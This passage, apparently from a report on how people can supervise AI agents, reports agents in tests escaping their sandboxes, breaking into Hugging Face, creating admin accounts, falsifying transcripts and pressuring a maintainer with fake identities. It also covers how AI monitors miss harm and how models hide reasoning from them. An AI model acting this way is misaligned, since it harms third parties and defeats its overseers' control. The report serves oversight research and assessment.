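The number of pull requests that went without human review grew faster than their share, because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they couldn't keep up with the growth in volume.

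They also don't seem to have approved AI-written code with little scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

Meanwhile, the usual indicators of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't show whether review was as good as before.

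The merge rate reflects reviewers' decisions, so if they become less strict and merge more faulty changes, the rate stays the same or rises. Reversals are better evidence, but they happen only after somebody notices a fault. Suppose 2% of merged changes have a serious fault, and developers notice and reverse half of those, or 1% of all merged changes. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 4%, but developers read less of the code and noticed only a quarter of the faulty changes, they would still reverse 1%.

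The indicators also leave out security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain over the years. Developers may have applied the AI label mostly to safer changes. Even if quality didn't decline, the reason might be the automated reviewers or better coding models. To find out whether human review was still working, the company would need to plant faults in code changes to see whether reviewers catch them, or have changes reviewed a second time by someone who hasn't seen the first review.

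The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. But public projects show a similar pattern in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations on the code-sharing platform GitHub. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) with no trace of AI, but under 30% of those from operators of agent fleets. The agents can't explain the whole gap, because only about half of these operators' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

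A reviewer also depends on the agent's record of its work, and the longer the task, the more tempting it is to read a summary instead of the full record. At the benefits office, properly reading the log of a single claim with 40 actions might take half an hour. At that rate, reading the logs of all 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, more than ten times what the caseworkers have.

### How quickly did supervisors notice in 2026?

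In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were not supposed to have internet access. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described what its staff saw and when they acted.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report records no halt |
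| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that an intruder controlled an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
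| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | Connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI took at least a week to trace it to its own agents. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and announced it. The delay was 55 days if counted from the first sign that staff saw, on 26 May.

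So people noticed warning signs several times before they understood them. The responders on 5 July dealt with the damage they could see, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. The tests resumed two days later, and within a day agents had reached the internet by another route. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Whether the advice on 27 June was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

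The agents also kept going after they were noticed. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. Responders then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which could have stayed usable after the tests ended.

Outside investigators had trouble reconstructing events even afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If each took four hours to read, one person would need about three years for all of them. The investigators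 left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the dates in the table rely on what the company reported.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed a similar problem sooner. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July, a general security alert flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour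 of the alert.

AISI's staff acted quickly once they knew, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. They had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

That maintainer wasn't supervising the agent and had no part in AISI's exercise. The refusal worked because the project required a person's approval before the code could take effect. This is good evidence that an approval requirement can stop a persistent agent, but one success doesn't show how often it will. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance.

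A third incident took much longer to come to light. An agent opened non-public Australian Medicare files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI's delay in telling the government also matters to the people whose information was in such files, because nobody outside the company could respond until it did.

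### What carries over to ordinary deployments

These incidents happened in tests or training runs, some of them with safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the filters and instructions its products use, and one of the two models was a prototype it never meant to release. Some of the tasks were impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe no permitted solution existed.

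AISI's ten runs in 122 therefore don't mean that 8% of office tasks will go wrong in this way. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it repeated its test with the setup and instructions of its public chatbot. OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it designed after the incident, but a decrease is plausible.

How people handled the incidents is more relevant. Alerts went to people who lacked some of the relevant information, staff repaired one fault without finding its cause, and outsiders noticed what was happening before the supervisors did. These failures didn't depend on the models' filters. OpenAI and AISI also employ security specialists who know that a hacking test may produce hacking, so a benefits office with no such staff would probably be slower to notice a problem. But its agent would have far fewer tools and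 less reason to hide what it was doing.

The known delays may also make supervision look faster than it is, because a list like this one can't include incidents that nobody has noticed.

### What an assessor should measure

The most direct lesson of these incidents is to measure how long people take to notice what an agent has done. The benefits office can do this with a stop drill like the one described earlier, using a harmful sequence such as the letter to the old address. The clock should start at the agent's first wrong step, and the tester should record separately when a person first sees a sign of trouble and when somebody understands it. A test that recorded only the first sign would credit OpenAI's staff with noticing the problem on 26 May, when they had seen a sign of it but not yet understood it. In the letter example, the caseworkers have 14 days between the wrong choice and the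 suspension to catch the error.

The results must include sequences that nobody noticed. If the caseworkers noticed 12 of 20 after a median of two days and never noticed the other eight, reporting only the median would be misleading. The assessor should also report that 40% were still undetected when the test ended.

The assessor should carefully calculate the share of actions that a person sees. With 30,000 approval requests, the caseworkers would see at most 7.5% of the agent's 400,000 actions. If a standing rule approved half of those requests in advance, that maximum would fall to 3.75%, even though the office's policy hadn't changed. Reading a summary shouldn't count as seeing the actions in it. Since most actions are trivial, the assessor should also calculate the share for those that could harm a claimant.

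Checking actions one at a time isn't enough to find harm that builds up over many of them. The office should also follow some claims from beginning to end, using logs that the agent can't alter. At half an hour each, 100 randomly chosen claims would take 50 hours, about a tenth of the caseworkers' time. At the error rate assumed earlier, about four would contain a wrong action. That is too few for a precise estimate of the error rate, but the caseworkers would see how the agent's mistakes arise and could choose better points to require approval.

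Success of interruption is the share of attempts to stop the agent that succeed before the harm occurs. The assessor should check that stopping the agent also stops any letters it has queued, programs it has started and other agents it has brought in. The office should also cancel any passwords or accounts that the agent obtained. An interruption can itself cause harm if it comes between two linked steps, for example after the agent has suspended a claim but before it has sent the letter explaining how to appeal.

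Finally, the assessor should check whether the agent's permissions match what people supervise. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody watched in real time what else they did with it. The benefits agent might need to email only claimants but have an account that lets it email anyone. It might also be able to open medical records that few claims require. Each permission may look acceptable alone, but together they would let the agent send a claimant's medical history to a stranger without a caseworker's approval.

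To check this, the assessor can list everything the agent's account allows and write beside each permission which person or technical limit would stop its misuse. If nothing would stop the misuse of a permission, the office should remove it or start supervising its use. This check takes a few hours and needs no test claims, so it makes sense to do it before the other measurements. The assessor should repeat it whenever someone connects the agent to a new tool.

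## Can other AI systems do the supervising?

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the outputs, actions or written reasoning of another. Organisations use monitors because AI agents do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow. The benefits office's four caseworkers would have 4.3 seconds for each of the agent's 400,000 monthly actions, whereas a monitor could check them all. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example from software, where nobody can practically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another.

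### Flagging and blocking

Some monitors flag suspicious actions for a person and let the agent carry on. This works if the person has time to respond. If a monitor flagged the benefits agent's letter to the claimant's old address, a caseworker would have 14 days to correct the mistake before the suspension. But if the agent stopped a payment an hour before the payment run, a caseworker might see the flag too late.

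Other monitors block an action before it happens. According to Inc. Russia, Watcher, a product from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, checks a coding agent's next action before it runs. A fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it. But blocking also delays harmless actions. If a monitor wrongly blocked 1% of the benefits agent's actions, about 4,000 harmless actions a month would wait for someone to release them. About 300 of those would be actions that send a letter, change a record or stop a payment.

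NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI checks its agents in stages. Simple classifiers scan most activity for worrying patterns inside the model. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the cases that still look suspicious. The most urgent alerts go to people. But in the version that monitors some customers' agents, OpenAI doesn't routinely pass cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation, and business customers can choose to receive alerts. A benefits office that bought such an agent would have to appoint someone to receive them.

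Some monitoring detects problems too late to prevent them. An analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their internal coding agents only after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive after colleagues had merged the code (summarised in Help Net Security, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, 2026).

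### Critique and debate

AI can also help a person judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In critique, one AI system looks for faults in another's work and points the person to the evidence. A caseworker working alone might need half an hour to find the benefits agent's mistake in a log of 40 actions. If a critic reported that the letter went to an address the claimant had left in March, and linked to the change-of-address form, the caseworker could confirm the mistake in about a minute. Critique relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. This is true of an old address, but probably not of a wrong judgement about whether two people who share a flat live as a couple.

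In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. One might argue that the claimant ignored a request for documents, and the other that the request never arrived. The caseworker then sees objections that a single explanation would leave out. But debate helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Otherwise, the caseworker may choose the more persuasive argument even when it is wrong. This danger grows as the systems become more capable than the person judging them. If both systems overlook the change of address, the caseworker won't hear about it.

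The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that human review is less independent when a coding agent explains its own work, because reviewers tend to accept the explanation. An AI-written critique could correct this tendency or give reviewers something else to defer to.

The office can find out by giving critiques of seeded claims to some caseworkers but not others. Some of the critiques should be wrong, because unfounded objections can lead caseworkers to overturn many correct decisions. Suppose that 9,900 of the month's 10,000 decisions are correct, as before, and the critic objects to 5% of the correct ones. If caseworkers accept a fifth of those objections, they will overturn 99 correct decisions, almost as many as the 100 errors they were trying to find.

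### How to evaluate a monitor

A monitor's detection rate, like a caseworker's, means little without the false-alarm rate. To compare monitors fairly, a tester should set them all to the same false-alarm rate, one the staff can handle, and measure how many harmful actions each one catches. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of harmful actions with 5% false alarms, and another catches 85% with 0.5%. On the bell-curve assumptions described earlier, if the tester raised the first monitor's threshold until it also had 0.5% false alarms, it would catch only about 76%, fewer than the second.

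The test cases should also differ from those the developers used to build the monitor. UK AISI describes how a monitor for detecting cheating was revised several times to reduce false alarms, and how its misses were estimated from examples people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, which is sensible because those examples include only the cheating somebody noticed. At the benefits office, the tester could withhold all examples of some kinds of harm from the supplier. If the supplier built the monitor using cases of misread payslips, the tester could test it with cases of letters sent to old addresses.

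OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face break-in with its expanded monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had no such monitors running on the tests where the incident began, so the replay shows the value of monitoring such tests. It is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar incidents, because OpenAI expanded them in response to this one. The company also tests them on simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but it published no detection rates with its description.

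Assessors can't yet rely on an accepted test. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report in which NIST, the US standards institute, found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use. The assessor therefore has to examine how the supplier obtained its figures. For instance, if a supplier claims with 95% confidence that its monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 actions, the monitor would have to check about 3,000 harmless actions without flagging any.

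### Ninety true alerts among 10,090

Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its 10,089 alerts would be correct.

The monitor would cut the number of actions to check by 99%, but the caseworkers still couldn't check all the rest. In a month of 400,000 actions, the benefits office would receive about 4,036 alerts, 36 of them real. At 15 minutes each, the caseworkers could investigate 1,920 alerts in their 480 hours, including about 17 of the real ones. They would also find it hard to stay attentive, because real alerts would be about as rare as wrong recommendations were in their earlier reviews.

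A stricter threshold can help, even though the monitor then catches less.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts a month | Real alerts | Real alerts that caseworkers have time to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 4,036 | 36 | 17 |
| 0.47% | 84% | 1,920 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 428 | 28 | 28 |

The middle setting shows people the most real alerts, but it takes up all their time. The strictest setting takes 107 hours and still gets 11 more real alerts investigated than the original setting. These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, so the office would have to measure the rates at each threshold. It would also have to time some investigations. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic review only about 30 summaries a week from the company's monitoring of its coding agents.

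### When two monitors miss the same thing

The office could add another monitor to check the actions that the original one passes. As with the double check of biometric matches, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, the pair misses 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same actions. Between these extremes, with m for the miss rate of each monitor and ρ for the correlation between their misses,

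share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.44, 5% of harmful actions get past both. With 40 harmful actions a month, both monitors would miss the same two on average. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action only once every two or three months.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the figure of 0.44 from a study of AI systems that judge other systems' answers. Nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that judging answers differs from auditing. They also link the problem to older software research, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict.

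AI models make similar mistakes on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

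Evidence conflicts on whether buying the monitor from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference in error similarity between pairs from the same family and other pairs. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested monitors.

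The assessor can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same 100 seeded harmful actions. If each misses ten and the errors are independent, they should share about one miss. If they share six, the second monitor adds much less than its own detection rate suggests.

A different kind of check may be more useful than another model. A fixed rule could hold any letter that isn't addressed to the claimant's most recent address. It would catch the agent's mistake even if every AI model missed it, but it wouldn't catch other kinds of mistakes. A caseworker shares no software with the agent but may still miss the same difficult cases.

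### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why monitors can learn from this text. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of reasoning steps before it produces its next piece of text. For longer reasoning, the model has to write down intermediate results to use later, much as a person does long division on paper. People can usually read this text because models learn to write from human language. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to.

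The approach works best when harm takes planning. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. It also reports that a weaker monitor improved with more computing time, and that asking the model follow-up questions helped. But the benefits agent needs little reasoning to choose the wrong address, and its text may show only an honest mistake.

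The text can also leave out what influenced an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Later researchers objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so omitting it doesn't make the whole explanation misleading.

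Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Training could make the reasoning harder to read, or reward models for reasoning that merely looks acceptable. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. For this reason, OpenAI does not change a model's reward when its monitors flag a training sample. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared GPT-6 Astra's architecture would encourage other companies to build models that write down even less of their reasoning.

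In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid the monitors, it sometimes went undetected.

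OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests and that Astra generally behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor had detected half as much of it. Astra also did better in other behavioural tests, so a real improvement probably explains at least part of the difference.

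The trend seems likely to continue. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but they expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for the UK's AISI that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

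AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models AISI had tested before could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way. The result is evidence against the argument that models have to write down long reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

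More reasoning text doesn't always help the monitor. In another AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The two models belong to the same family, so they may share blind spots. An office whose monitor reads the agent's reasoning should test the monitor with and without that text, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

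### Is this still human supervision?

Supporters of AI monitors argue that the monitors let people supervise AI at a scale where human supervision would otherwise fail. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, said nobody could have made sense of so much data without AI. People still decide what the monitor looks for, set its threshold and respond to its alerts.

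Sceptics reply that people then see only what the monitor selects. With the original threshold, almost 396,000 of the benefits agent's 400,000 monthly actions would pass without an alert. The technology writer Simon Willison also worries that a model may suspect another model is watching and try to deceive the watcher. Inc. Russia reports that he prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools.

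The EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and a good monitor could help them do so. But under the ICO's draft criteria for data protection, a person has to assess each decision. If the monitor flags nothing in a claim and no caseworker looks at it, the decision counts as solely automated, however good the monitor is.

It seems most accurate to treat the monitor as part of the system that people supervise. A monitor that blocks actions on its own is a technical control. People supervise the agent and its monitor together if they can find out when the monitor fails and change what happens next. The office could then truthfully say that people supervise a monitored agent, but not that they review its actions.

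### What an assessor should require

Someone other than the supplier should validate the monitor and report its detection and false-alarm rates together. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An assessor should treat such a fix as unproven until someone independent has tested it. The office should also repeat the validation when it changes the agent, because the monitor may still be tuned to the old agent's behaviour.

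People should review a random sample of the actions that the monitor didn't flag. OpenAI sends its AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its simplest classifiers don't flag. This can reveal what the classifiers miss, unless the reviewer misses it too.

With the strictest threshold in the table, the monitor would miss 12 harmful actions a month among almost 400,000 unflagged ones. People reviewing a random sample of 500 would need 42 hours, at five minutes each, and would probably find none of the 12. Finding none would show only that the monitor probably misses fewer than about 2,400 harmful actions a month, so the office has to use seeded actions to estimate the detection rate. The sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal that the monitor has stopped working, or uncover a common kind of harm that nobody thought to seed. The office could make such discoveries more likely by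 drawing most of the sample from the 30,000 actions that send a letter, change a record or stop a payment.

Finally, the assessor should ask for the name of the person who acts on alerts. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that AI companies' published safety frameworks often don't name anyone with the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside the company may have that power, but outsiders can't check.

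That person also has to be on duty. Because of false alarms, OpenAI alerts staff at any hour only about the training of its most advanced models. It sends other urgent notifications only during working hours and has switched them off for its employees' use of the coding agent. The company is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The benefits office could similarly name a caseworker for each shift with the authority to stop the agent without asking the manager. If an alert about a suspension arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the software could delay the suspension until that caseworker looked at it on Monday, so the claimant would still receive the weekend's payment.

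## How should an assessment change as systems become more capable?

Suppose the benefits office goes back to its original software, which only recommends payment or suspension, and hires the 21 caseworkers needed to check all 10,000 recommendations properly. An assessor tests the caseworkers with seeded errors, finds that they catch 80%, and passes the deployment. A few months later, the supplier installs a better model. It makes a fifth as many errors, but the caseworkers now catch only 30% of them.

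| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a month | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that caseworkers catch | 80 | 6 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 20 | 14 |

Leaving aside false alarms, claimants are better off because fewer errors reach them, even though supervision is much weaker and the detection rate has fallen sharply. An office that tracked only one of these changes would miss the other, so the assessor should report the total risk and the performance of supervision separately.

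Weak supervision matters even while total errors are low, because the office also relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes if the software gets worse. If a faulty update pushed the error rate back to 1% and caseworkers still caught only 30% of errors, 70 a month would reach claimants. The break-even point for false alarms also falls, from 80 wrongly overturned recommendations a month to six.

The software now makes errors one-fifth as often, so finding the same number takes five times as much checking. A colleague rechecking random files would once have needed about 3,000 files, or 750 hours, to find 30 errors. Finding 30 now takes 15,000 files and 3,750 hours. The office's log of caught errors can't replace this rechecking because it overstates the improvement. Logged errors fell from 80 to 6, a 13-fold drop, while the software's actual error rate fell only fivefold.

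Detection can fall this far without any caseworker getting worse. Suppose 80 of the old model's errors were misread payslips and 20 were subtler mistakes, and caseworkers caught 95% of the misread payslips and 20% of the subtler mistakes. If the new model misreads only three payslips a month and makes 17 subtle mistakes, the same caseworkers will catch about six of the 20 errors. An assessor who reran the original test with the same mix of seeded errors would measure 80% again and renew the pass. The new test has to include the kinds of error that the new model makes.

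*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a similar separation for companies that deploy AI agents. An evaluator would report the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of a specific combination of people and AI, rather than certify the agent alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. A better model may reduce the oversight needed, but the gap can still widen if the office responds by cutting review hours or giving the software more to decide.

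### Do supervisors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was active only on some dates, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from about three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from about three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

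The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they started using the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with AI or without it, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between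 the two groups of patients a major concern. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and those rates may have been unusually high by chance.

A later trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

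Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But caseworkers at the benefits office use the software every day, so they would have no such break in which to recover. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

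The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a Japanese study reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* is much more confident that better AI erodes the competence needed to oversee it, but it is an opinion piece with no new measurements. An assessor should treat loss of skill as a plausible risk to test for.

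Some supervisors may never acquire the skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Similarly, a caseworker who joined after the software arrived may never have decided a claim alone.

The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots practice flying without autopilot. This practice can also serve as a test. Twice a year, the office could give its caseworkers 200 past claims without the system's recommendations and compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. Two rounds of 200 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Each round would take at least 50 hours, or 2% of the team's review time for one month.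 The office should draw each round's claims at random from one fixed collection. Otherwise, a change in the claims could look like a change in skill, as may have happened in Poland.

Testing caseworkers without the software shows whether they can still do the job, but not whether they notice mistakes in the software's recommendations. The office therefore also needs to seed errors in those recommendations. If caseworkers do as well unaided as before but catch fewer seeded errors of the same kinds, they are probably deferring to the software or short of time. If they do worse on both, they may be losing the skill.

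### Estimating the limit in advance

The capability gap is how much better the supervised system is than its supervisors at a given task. According to the World Economic Forum piece, human experts score about 65% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model scored 94% in 2026. Exam questions differ from benefit claims, but an office can't assume that its supervisors will remain better than the system at judging claims.

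METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, measures growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the horizon doubled every four months, in line with several recent estimates, an agent that could manage one-hour tasks when it passed an assessment would manage eight-hour tasks a year later.

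METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours. A time horizon also doesn't show how long an agent can safely work alone, because the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length.

Researchers use an experiment called sandwiching to test whether people can supervise a system that is more capable than they are. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the model as "sandwiched" between non-experts, who can't do the task or oversee the model without help, and experts, who can judge the result. The non-experts supervise the model with some aid, and the researchers measure how close they come to what experts achieve. In the paper's own version, non-experts steer a model that writes a software requirements document, and an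 expert judges how well it matches what the user wanted.

The benefits office could ask new recruits to review claims seeded with errors, with and without an AI critic, while senior caseworkers hold the answers. Suppose recruits catch 30% of the errors alone and 60% with the critic, and senior caseworkers catch 85%. The critic closes 30 of the 55 percentage points between recruits and senior caseworkers. This is encouraging only for errors that the senior caseworkers recognise, and once the system is more capable than everyone in the office, nobody there can write the answer key.

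Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. The chance that the Guard wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to the models' general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line, and levels off once a player has mastered the game.

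| Game | The Guard's task | What happened as models became more able | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden malicious function | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
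| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Monitors improved, escapers barely changed | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so the result for debate is barely better than guessing, even though it looks the best. In Backdoor Code, the more capable attackers did better mainly because more of their code worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

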